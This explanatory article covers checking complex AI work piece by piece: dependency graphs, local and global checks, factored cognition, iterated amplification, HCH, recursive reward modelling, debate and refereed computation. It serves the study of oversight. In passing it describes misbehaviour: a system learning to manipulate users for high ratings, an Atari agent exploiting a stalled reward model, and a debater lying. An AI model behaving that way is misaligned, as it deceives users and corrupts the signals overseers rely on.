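# Checking complex AI work piece by piece, and how dependencies between subtasks limit it

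## What does it mean to check an AI's work piece by piece?

Checking an AI system's work piece by piece means dividing a large output, such as a program, a research report or a long plan, into parts that a person can judge, then using the verdicts on the parts to decide whether the whole is right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied the idea since at least 2018 because they expect AI systems to produce work that no single person can judge by reading it through. Judging the whole from its parts is difficult because the parts usually depend on one another, and a verdict on one may be worth little until someone has checked another.

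In software, the shortage of human reviewers is already measurable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the code.) By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as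 before without comment.

The company paid for AI tools without limit and pushed its staff to use them, so He and colleagues read their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They also found no sudden drop in quality, as developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. This is weak evidence, because a count of undone changes misses most defects that nobody has noticed yet. In academic publishing, Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing*, without measuring it, that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

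These figures measure volume, but a single piece of work can also be too large or too specialised for anyone to judge, however much time the reviewers have. Dividing the work helps with size because it produces checks small enough for many people to do in parallel, or for one person to do with an AI assistant. It does not by itself reduce the volume of work to review and may add to it, because someone must check both the parts and how they fit together.

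### Terms, and an invented flood barrier

A *decomposition* divides a task into subtasks and gives a rule for combining their results. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of summarising a book. Each worker summarises one chapter, page or paragraph, and someone combines the summaries into larger ones. According to CeSIA, the subtasks of a good decomposition should be independent, so that a worker can finish one without knowing the others or the whole task.

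Real tasks can seldom be split into pieces that can be checked entirely on their own. If the last chapter of a detective novel reveals the gardener as the murderer, a summary of that chapter means little to a reader who does not know who the gardener is. This is a *dependency*, which means that one subtask's correctness or meaning rests on the result of another. People tend to overlook dependencies until one causes a bug. The problem predates modern AI. As *Lifeworld Analysis* recounts, Herbert Simon argued that complex systems had to be "nearly decomposable", like a building whose walls keep activity in one room from much affecting the next. Gerald Sussman, analysing the task of stacking blocks, classified the ways in which subgoals interact when someone tries to separate them.

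In this invented example, an AI system estimates the cost of a flood barrier. It takes a peak water level of 3.2 m and adds a margin of 0.8 m to get a height of 4.0 m. It then multiplies the height by a length of 500 m to get an area of 2,000 square metres. At $2,000 a square metre, the barrier costs $4.0 million.

A *dependency graph* is a diagram that shows subtasks as points and dependencies as arrows. The graph for the barrier has seven points. Arrows run from the water level and the margin to the height, from the height and the length to the area, and from the area and the price to the cost. No arrow leads into the water level, the margin, the length or the price, because the AI system took those four figures from outside the calculation.

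| Subtask | Result | What its checker needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Peak water level | 3.2 m | Water-level records, and the method that turns them into a peak |
| Margin | 0.8 m | The safety standard, or the reasoning behind the choice |
| Height | 4.0 m | 3.2 m and 0.8 m |
| Length | 500 m | A survey of the site |
| Area | 2,000 m² | 4.0 m and 500 m |
| Price | $2,000 per m² | Builders' quotes for comparable barriers |
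| Cost | $4.0 million | 2,000 m² and $2,000 per m² |

Someone who checks a single row of this table is making a *local check*, which looks only at one subtask's content and the results it directly uses. The approach is appealing because such a check can be quick and require no specialist knowledge. The person who checks the cost only has to multiply two numbers, which takes a few seconds and can be done without being told about the water or knowing any hydrology.

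Now suppose that the builders' quotes were all for walls about two metres high, and that taller walls cost more per square metre. The person checking the price sees the quotes but not the wall's height, the person checking the height doesn't see the price, and the person checking the cost sees the wall's area but not its height. All three can reasonably approve their parts. To catch the mismatch, someone has to compare the price with the height, even though no arrow joins them. A check that must consider many or all subtasks together is a *global check*. A global check is easy in a graph of seven points, since one person can read the whole table, but in a program of a million lines it may be as hard as the original task.

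Once somebody finds the mismatch, the overseer has to *backtrack*, which means returning to an earlier step, or to the decomposition itself, and revising it because a later check failed. She may ask for new quotes for four-metre walls and keep the rest of the calculation. Or she may decide that a price per square metre was the wrong thing to ask for, drop the area step, and have the barrier priced by the metre of length at its actual height. New quotes require her to repeat one step and do one new multiplication. A new decomposition can make earlier checks useless, because the subtasks they covered may no longer exist.

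### Three things to ask a checker

An overseer who hands a checker the line "4.0 m × 500 m = 2,000 m²" could want to know any of three things:

- whether the step follows from its inputs;
- whether the inputs are right;
- whether these were the right steps to take.

Whether the step follows is a matter of arithmetic here, and a local check settles it.

Someone checking the area calculation cannot tell from that line alone whether its inputs are right. The length came from a survey and the height from an earlier step, so checking the height means following the arrows back to the water level and the margin. No arrows lead further back, so somebody has to check those figures against the real world. If the AI system misread the water-level records, the later arithmetic is still correct but uses a wrong number. How such an error spreads depends on the shape of the graph.

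The decomposition itself may not contain the right steps. The estimate has no row for foundations, gates, land or upkeep. Nobody has asked whether water will run round the ends of a 500-metre wall, or whether raising the houses would be cheaper. A forgotten subtask is not in the graph, so no checker is responsible for it, and carefully checking the existing rows will not reveal it. Someone has to compare the whole list of subtasks with what the client wanted.

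The meaning of "every step passed review" depends on what the overseer checked. If the overseer asked only whether each step followed from its inputs, every step can pass and the overall result can still be badly wrong.

### Crisp and fuzzy subtasks

Some subtasks also have no agreed standard for a correct answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts the alignment researcher Jan Leike's 2024 distinction between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks, which are two ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

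Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer correct, but people do it well. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. People can agree on the answer to such a task and still be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were when they widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light.

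The three calculations in the barrier estimate are crisp, but the margin is fuzzy, because one competent engineer might choose half a metre and another a full metre, and each could defend the choice. The margin is only one of the seven rows, but it accounts for $800,000 of the $4.0 million.

Baig, Joren and Benton measured how far experts diverge on a fuzzy judgement in *TASTE*. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with colleagues outside the pair rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, but these made up only 65 of 353 comparisons,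 and agreement on the rest stayed near chance. The best model tested matched the experts less often than other experts would. On a filtered set of 92 pairs with a clear favourite, it chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other experts.

How an overseer should handle disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If the cause is inattention or misreading, the overseer can add checkers and average their verdicts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), a study of experts evaluating business proposals, suggests that the experts disagreed because they applied different but reasonable standards. Averaging such verdicts may produce a number that matches nobody's standard. The overseer therefore has to say which standard applies before the check begins, and choosing one is itself a judgement.

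Bowkis and colleagues think that some of a task's fuzziness will remain after it is divided into subtasks. Their example is an assessment of whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. One subtask would be to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and experts may disagree about that as much as about anything else in the assessment. Judgement is also needed in work that looks like simply running tests, such as automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. A person or an AI must still choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous result. They argue that decomposition is still useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the main task. They regard it as an open question how far that holds for alignment research.

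### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored cognition* means doing or judging a hard intellectual task by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks. The term comes from the research non-profit Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* starts from what a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. A person can answer many questions in that time, but not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics, because they would first need longer to learn the basics. The project explores whether people who each make a small contribution, without knowing the big picture, can together answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Ought also sees dividing tasks this way as a prerequisite for making language models' reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily.

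The *factored cognition hypothesis* is the claim that every question can be broken into pieces that a person can handle in limited time, and whose results combine into the correct answer. The claim would be nearly trivial if each person had a lifetime to work on a piece. In the more demanding version of the hypothesis, people must be able to *produce* the answer piece by piece. The weaker version only requires that they can *judge* an answer that somebody, perhaps an AI system, supplies with a tree of supporting claims, where a person can verify each claim at the end of a branch. The main training methods built on decomposition each rely on some version of the hypothesis.

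It would be false if there were even one question whose correct answer depends on a judgement that nobody can make in the time allowed and that further division doesn't make easier. The usual candidate for a counterexample is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose reported way of solving problems doesn't look like a series of small tasks. Rohin Shah, quoted by Harth in the essay *Intuition*, describes him as meeting a very hard problem, asking himself what form the answer should take, seeing that it should be a continued fraction, and then simply having the answer.

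This is a serious objection to the producing version, but a weaker one to the judging version, because an answer reached all at once can still have a justification that people can check in pieces. Harth mentions someone who feels at once that a conjecture is true and two minutes later finds a short proof. The proof is not why the person believed the conjecture, but other people can check it line by line.

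Harth's version of the objection also applies to judging. On this view, all thinking consists of mental operations whose inner workings the thinker cannot see, such as catching a ball, multiplying small numbers, or sensing that a chess position is promising. Any decomposition ends in a step that happens inside one person's head and can use only the operations that person already has. New operations usually come from talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours, which cannot fit into a short task. Choosing an expert as the worker gives the scheme better operations to start with, but it can add few new ones afterwards. If some correct answers can be recognised only by a person who has spent years with the whole subject, both versions of the hypothesis are false for those answers.

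One experiment can't settle whether the hypothesis is true. It says that a suitable decomposition exists for every problem, so a team that fails to solve a problem in pieces may only have divided it badly, and a team that succeeds has shown only that the approach works for that problem. An overseer checking a particular piece of work only needs that work to be divisible into pieces that people can judge. But she also needs someone to find the division with the resources she has, which the hypothesis doesn't guarantee.

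## How do amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate build a large judgement from small ones?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three methods for training AI systems on work that no single person can judge. All three divide the work, but they differ in who divides it. In iterated amplification, a person picks the subquestions. In recursive reward modelling, a person splits up the evaluation and gives parts of it to AI assistants. In debate, an AI system picks the part of its opponent's argument that the judge should look at.

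A model learns from a *training signal*, meaning examples, labels or scores that separate good outputs from bad ones. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are all meant for tasks where that signal is hard to get. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which nobody can demonstrate or grade. Trainers could wait several years to see how the economy did, but a model would learn very slowly that way. They could also reward something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard enough to raise that number may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

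### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model on the answers that a person gives when copies of the same model help them. The person reads a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would be useful, and a copy of the model answers it. The person repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, using the earlier answers to choose each new subquestion, and then answers the original question. The model then learns to produce that answer from the question alone. As long as a person with several copies does at least slightly better than one copy, the model can improve, and its copies can then give the person better help.

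Human time is expensive, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model that imitates the person. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. Draw a question, let the person answer it with the copies' help, and record every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. Train the imitator on these records to predict what the person asks and how they answer.
3. Draw many more questions and let the imitator answer them with the copies' help, in the person's place.
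4. Train the main model to give those answers directly.

At the start, the main model answers at random, so it can't help the person. The person can still answer easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns those answers too. The range of questions the model can handle slowly grows.

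One of the paper's examples is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model split these questions further, down to details such as the interest rate on the debt. To combine the answers, the person has to decide how to weigh costs against benefits and which risks are acceptable. No outside measure defines a good answer, so the model has to learn the person's values from how they combine the subanswers.

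After training, the model answers in a single step. The subquestions were used only to produce training data, and the model may have learned a quite different way of reaching the answer. An overseer who wants to check an answer piece by piece therefore has no steps to inspect and has to ask for a new decomposition.

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles, using small neural networks. In one puzzle, the system is given a *permutation*, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and must find where an item ends up after the rule has been applied many times. Suppose the question is where item *x* is after 13 moves. The first subquestion is where *x* is after 6 moves. If the answer is *y*, the next subquestion is where *y* is after 6 more. If that answer is *z*, looking up *z* in the rule gives the position after the 13th move. The other puzzles include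 evaluating chains of definitions and finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program, rather than a person, divided the questions into subquestions.

The networks learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly slower than networks trained directly on the correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification used the dividing program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. On the permutation puzzle, the assisted answers at each level were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, because each assisted answer depends on several of those answers being right.

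These results show that the loop can work when someone already has a good decomposition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, so the results neither support nor weaken the factored cognition hypothesis.

### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes the ideal that amplification approximates. HCH is a recursive acronym for the post's title. A man called Hugh can put questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so each copy of Hugh can consult further copies. Nobody could build the full tree of copies, but researchers can reason about it as a definite target.

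No one knows how much such a tree could do. In the comments, Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, might let people who know no calculus reach general relativity. He added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains over a billion working days, but a commenter objected that nobody in it could become fluent in calculus in a single day.

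In the basic version of HCH, information travels only up and down the tree. Vaniver, another commenter, noted that different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times because none can see the others' work. One branch can use another's result only if somebody above both passes it on. Suppose Hugh is pricing the flood barrier from the previous section. He asks for the height, gets 4.0 m, and then asks what builders charge per square metre for a four-metre wall. The height reaches the price branch because Hugh wrote it into the question. If he asks only for "the price per square metre", he may get the $2,000 figure for two-metre walls and be unable to tell from the answer that it is the wrong one. Amplification can therefore represent any dependency that the person dividing the task knows about, but it has no automatic way to find the others.

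Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a way for branches to communicate. Hugh's messages can include a *pointer* to a copy that has already worked on something, and the recipient can send that copy follow-up questions. The copy working on the price could then ask the copy that worked on the height what kind of wall it had in mind. This helps only if Hugh passes on the pointer and the recipient thinks to ask the question.

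Long chains of dependencies are less of a problem than they look, because the copies don't have to work in parallel. Each can start after the previous one has finished, as in the permutation puzzle, where the second subquestion contains the answer to the first. This weakens an objection in *AGISF Week 4*, notes from a 2023 course in Paris, which lists inherently serial tasks among the reasons to doubt that decomposition can handle everything.

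Circular dependencies are harder. If question A needs the answer to B, B needs C and C needs A, the tree never reaches a question that somebody can answer directly. The definition of HCH then no longer determines a single set of answers. Several sets may be consistent with it, some of them bad, and Christiano agreed that ruling out the bad ones would take extra work. Vaniver suggested passing down the list of questions asked so far, so that a copy could recognise a loop.

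Whoever combines the answers from two branches has to notice when they conflict. The 2018 experiments used a simple check. To find the distance from *x* to *y*, the program asked which point comes right after *x* on the route, then looked up whether that point was next to *x*. If it wasn't, the program returned a question mark. This signalled to the level above that something below was wrong, but not which answer to revise. A person who receives such a signal has to judge how far to backtrack.

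### Recursive reward modelling

A *reward model* learns from a person's feedback to score outcomes as that person would. A second system, the *agent*, then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that this separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The person only has to judge results, while the agent works out which of its actions led to them.

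The approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer "yes" may require solving the problem oneself. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. This helps only when the answer has an explanation that the person can follow.

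Some results are too long or too technical for a person to evaluate alone. *Recursive* reward modelling trains a first agent on a simpler task that people can judge, then uses that agent to help people judge a second agent on a harder task. The second agent can help with a third, and so on. An agent might help by summarising data, finding relevant facts, or solving a subproblem that the person has split off.

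Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Scoring its work directly would be slow, because someone would have to read a whole book for every score. Instead, an assistant summarises the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop, and assesses how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs, and each is simpler than writing a novel, so people can train the assistant by ordinary reward modelling. The user reads the assistant's reports and gives the novel an overall evaluation, and the agent learns from that evaluation.

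Leike and colleagues leave it to the user to combine these reports, which depend on each other, and give no rule for settling conflicts between them. Suppose the plot summary has a duke dying in chapter 9, while the report on characters praises his change of heart in chapter 20. A user who reads both reports closely will see the conflict, but she still has to find out whether the mistake is in the novel or in one of the reports. If she only skims them, she will base her score on two incompatible accounts of the book.

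They do say that the division must be exhaustive, because a new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. In the flood-barrier estimate, the missing row for foundations could cause an error even if nobody tried to exploit it. Training makes such gaps more dangerous because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour that happens to exploit a gap in the evaluation. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which an agent trained against a reward model that had stopped learning. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game plummeted. To find gaps, they suggest that one agent propose a list of aspects to evaluate and another criticise the list for omissions. Feedback from real-world outcomes could also reveal omissions, though it may come late.

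Errors could also build up over the levels. If the plot summariser habitually leaves out loose ends, the user will reward novels that have them as highly as novels that don't, and the novelist won't learn to avoid them. If the novelist later helps the user judge a system that writes whole series of novels, the same fault can affect that larger task, and it may be difficult to trace back to the summariser. The user would also rely more on assistants with each level, because her share of the evaluation shrinks.

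Leike and colleagues call it an open question whether errors grow in this way. They suggest using several agents together, or training agents to look for one another's mistakes, so that small errors die out. If there is a limit on how far errors can grow, one can argue, much as in a proof by induction, that the whole hierarchy is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps people train the next. Without such a limit, later agents could be misaligned even if the first is aligned.

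### How one line of debate can stand for the whole tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, compete before a human judge. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information.

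In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, Bob wins. The judge then decides without having heard about Bali's beaches, Alaska's summer weather or other destinations such as Hawaii.

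All those considerations belong to a tree of possible arguments that is far too big to show the judge, so the debate follows one path through it. The judge can learn about the rest from that path because each debater could have taken any branch and chose the one most likely to win. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she should have used it, so the failure of this one is evidence that her others would have failed too. Similarly, a beginner who cannot judge a single move in Go can still learn something about the opening by counting the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

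Counting primes shows the mechanism more exactly. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to split the claim, so she must give counts for 1–8 and 9–16 that add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of hers must be false. Suppose she gives four and three.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
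| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks four additions, notes that 15 is 3 × 5, and awards Bob the win without examining the other 15 numbers. Each extra split doubles the range the debate can cover, so 20 splits cover about a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have lost no matter which ranges he challenged.

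Irving and colleagues generalise this with *complexity theory*, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In a debate about whether the answer to a question *q* is yes, Alice can force a win exactly when

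∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until *H* accepts her side. Without debate, the judge can answer only questions it can solve alone. With one statement from Alice, it can answer questions whose solutions it can check once it sees them. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

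The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always play optimally, and a judge that never makes a mistake in applying its algorithm. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know the true count in every range. If he doesn't, his challenge is a guess, and the judge learns little about the rest of the tree from the one path it sees. In practice, a debater may know that an argument is flawed without being able to locate the flaw. Irving and colleagues also assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and accept that only experiments can show where this holds.

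Later theory has extended the result without removing these conditions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs only about log *n* queries for a problem of size *n*. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adding cross-examination raises the class from PSPACE to the larger NEXP. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in at least one way.

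### Dependencies inside a debate

Debate has an advantage over amplification in finding dependencies that are missing from the graph. If Alice defends the $4.0 million price for the flood barrier, Bob can win by showing that the builders' quotes don't match the wall's height, even though the two come from different branches. In amplification, the person asking the questions would have to think of that comparison. Irving and colleagues argue more generally that debate can work even when good subquestions are superhumanly difficult to come up with, because a debater finds them.

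The method must also stop Alice from changing her story to suit the branch that Bob attacks. In the prime example, she has to commit to both halves before he chooses one. Irving and colleagues tested the effect of such a commitment in 2018 using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only a few pixels of each picture and identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The honest player won 88.9% of the six-pixel games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could settle on any wrong digit during the game. The players searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment was close to a test of ideal play in a very simple game and provides little evidence about arguments in words.

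A commitment also helps when the judge cannot follow the whole argument. In another of their examples, Alice claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in a particular lemma. By calling it the *first* mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she can't retreat to an earlier step whenever Bob answers her. The debate then narrows to one small inference for the judge to check. In theory the judge can view the argument through a sliding window of a few statements, though Irving and colleagues worry that people would make more mistakes that way.

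Debate is weaker where a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence at once. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it gives the right result in general. Random processes cause a related difficulty. In a weather simulation, for example, one debater could choose the chance events so that every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. The other then has no false step to point to, because the fault lies in the steps taken together. Irving and colleagues leave open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

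The three methods look fairly similar in complexity theory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* reports proofs that recursive reward modelling reaches PSPACE and that amplification reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. These proofs assume perfectly trained models, so they are a poor guide to which method an overseer should use. The differences in how the methods handle dependencies are a better guide.

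| | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Recursive debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the parts | The person answering the question | The user, perhaps with an agent that looks for omissions | The opponent, who picks a claim to attack |
| How an answer reaches another branch | The person writes it into a later subquestion | The user reads it in an assistant's report | A debater brings it up |
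| Who combines the results | The person, or a model that imitates them | The user, in one overall evaluation | A debater, while the judge checks the disputed step |
| What happens when branches conflict | The person must notice, then ask again or divide the question differently | The user must notice, or the conflict affects the score | The opponent can win by exposing it, if the debater has committed to both claims |

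## Which dependencies let local checks settle the whole?

Whether local checks are enough depends on what the overseer wants to establish, as well as on the dependency graph. Suppose an AI system draws up a timetable for building the flood barrier. Some tasks need the same crane, so they must not happen on the same day. The overseer could have any of three jobs:

- *confirming* that a finished timetable obeys every rule;
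- *finding* a timetable that obeys every rule, or repairing one that doesn't;
- *ruling out* something, such as a hidden flaw or a shorter timetable.

Confirming that a given timetable is valid is the easiest to divide. Even if a rule connects every pair among 100 tasks, there are only 4,950 pairs, and a checker can look at each pair without seeing the others. Finding a valid timetable is harder because each choice limits the rest. With ten possible days for each task, there are 10¹⁰⁰ timetables, far too many to try. To show that no valid timetable exists, the overseer has to show that all of them fail, which she can't do by inspecting any single timetable.

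### Confirming a calculation with a full record

A computer's calculation shows most clearly how confirming works. Let s₀ be the starting state, meaning everything in the computer's memory at the outset, and let s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T be the states after each of T steps. The final state is correct if s₀ is correct and

s_(t+1) = step(s_t) for every t from 0 to T − 1,

where "step" is the rule that the computer is supposed to follow. If the final state were wrong, there would have to be a first wrong state, and whoever checked the step leading into it would have seen it break the rule. One check of the start and T checks of single steps therefore settle the whole calculation.

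This holds even when the dependencies are dense. If each of 1,000 steps uses every earlier result, the checkers look up 499,500 results in total, but they never have to search for anything.

A step near the end of a calculation may also depend on a number stored near the start, and the checker needs to know that nothing has overwritten it since. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, handle this by adding to each step's record the time at which the computer last used the same piece of memory. They sort one copy of the records by the time of the step and another by the time of last use. Any error then appears as a conflict between two records, however far apart the steps are, for example when the number that a step reads differs from the number last written there.

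The record has to include every intermediate result. If the AI system writes "allowing for uncertainty, the margin is 0.8 m" and doesn't show how it got there, the checker has to work out the missing steps instead of just confirming them. Even with a full record, the checker can confirm only that the computer followed its rule, not that its inputs were right.

### Halving a dispute

Checking a million steps takes a long time, even if each one is easy. But if two parties do the same calculation and get different results, a referee can settle the dispute by carrying out a single step.

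The referee first asks both parties for their state after step 500,000. If the two states match, the parties must diverge in the second half, so the referee next asks for their states after step 750,000. If those differ, the dispute lies between steps 500,000 and 750,000. Each question halves the range, and after about 20 questions only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Both parties begin that step in the same state and end it in different states, so at least one of them broke the rule. The referee carries out the step to see which.

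Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) use this idea in *Refereed delegation of computation* to let a weak computer hand a calculation to several servers it doesn't trust. The computer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The prime-counting debate described earlier narrows a claim in much the same way, except that the opponent chooses which half to examine.

A computer's state can be many gigabytes, so the parties send a *hash* instead, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever anything in the state changes. The hash also commits a party to that state, because the party can't later produce a different state with the same hash. A party might still try to avoid losing by never answering, so *Dave* (2024), an algorithm for such disputes, makes a party that runs out of time forfeit the match. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version of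 the dispute procedure in which the referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory, though the two parties still have to do the whole calculation.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training neural networks. The referee first finds the training step where two trainers diverged, then the single mathematical operation within that step. Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. To avoid storing every state, the trainers save a limited number of checkpoints and rerun only the disputed stretch. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

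The two trainers must also produce exactly the same numbers if both are honest, which ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Different chips may add numbers in different orders, so two honest trainers could end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of operations, which made training and running a model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower on the chip they tested.

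Work that requires judgement is much harder to referee this way. Two honest people who summarise the same chapter will usually write different first sentences, and neither has broken a rule. The referee also looks inside the calculation only when the parties' answers differ, so a mistake they both make goes unnoticed.

### Finding a solution that obeys every rule

In computer science, a *constraint satisfaction problem*, or CSP, consists of variables, a list of possible values for each, and rules about which values can go together. In the timetable, the variables are the tasks and the values are the days. The rules are dependencies in both directions, since choosing a day for either task restricts the possible days for the other.

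Suppose three tasks, A, B and C, must each be done on Monday or Tuesday, and no two may share a day. A checker who looks only at A and B sees no problem, because whichever day A takes, B can take the other. The same holds for B and C and for A and C. Every pair passes, but no valid timetable exists, because with only two days, two of the three tasks must share one. If the overseer removes the rule that keeps A and C apart, both can go on Monday and B on Tuesday.

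A contradiction like this can extend over any number of tasks. Suppose 101 tasks are arranged in a ring, and each must be on a different day from its two neighbours. If only Monday and Tuesday are available, the days have to alternate around the ring, but because the number of tasks is odd, the last task clashes with the first. If a checker leaves out any one task, the other 100 have a valid timetable, so a check that covers 99% of the tasks can miss the contradiction.

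The pairwise test in these examples is called *arc consistency*. Two variables are arc consistent if every value still allowed for either one has at least one compatible value for the other. When a value has none, the checker deletes it and tests the neighbouring pairs again, because the deleted value may have been the only compatible one for some value of a neighbouring variable.

Local checks can settle a whole timetable without any guessing. Suppose a survey, foundations and a wall must be done in that order, each task takes a day, and three days are available. Comparing the survey with the foundations rules out day 3 for the survey and day 1 for the foundations, because either would leave no day for the other task. Comparing the foundations with the wall then rules out day 3 for the foundations and day 1 for the wall. Only day 2 is left for the foundations, so the survey must be on day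 1 and the wall on day 3.

Without such tests, a search can repeat the same failure many times. Suppose each of ten tasks has three options, and one choice for the first task leaves no option for the tenth. A program that fills in the tasks in order and backtracks one step at a time may try all 6,561 combinations of the eight tasks in between before it changes the first. Arc consistency removes the bad choice before the search starts. But it removes nothing in the case of A, B and C, because each option is compatible with at least one option for each of the other two.

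### Trees, and graphs that are nearly trees

Local tests are enough to find a schedule when the graph of rules is a *tree*, meaning it has no loops. Freuder (1982), in *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search*, explains why using a concept called *width*. The width of an ordering of the tasks is the largest number of earlier tasks that any one task shares a rule with. In a tree, the searcher can start at one task and work outwards, so each new task shares a rule with only one earlier task and the width is one. Arc consistency guarantees that at least one day is compatible with the earlier choice, so the searcher never has to backtrack. For 100 tasks and ten days, testing every rule requires checking fewer than 10,000 pairs of days.

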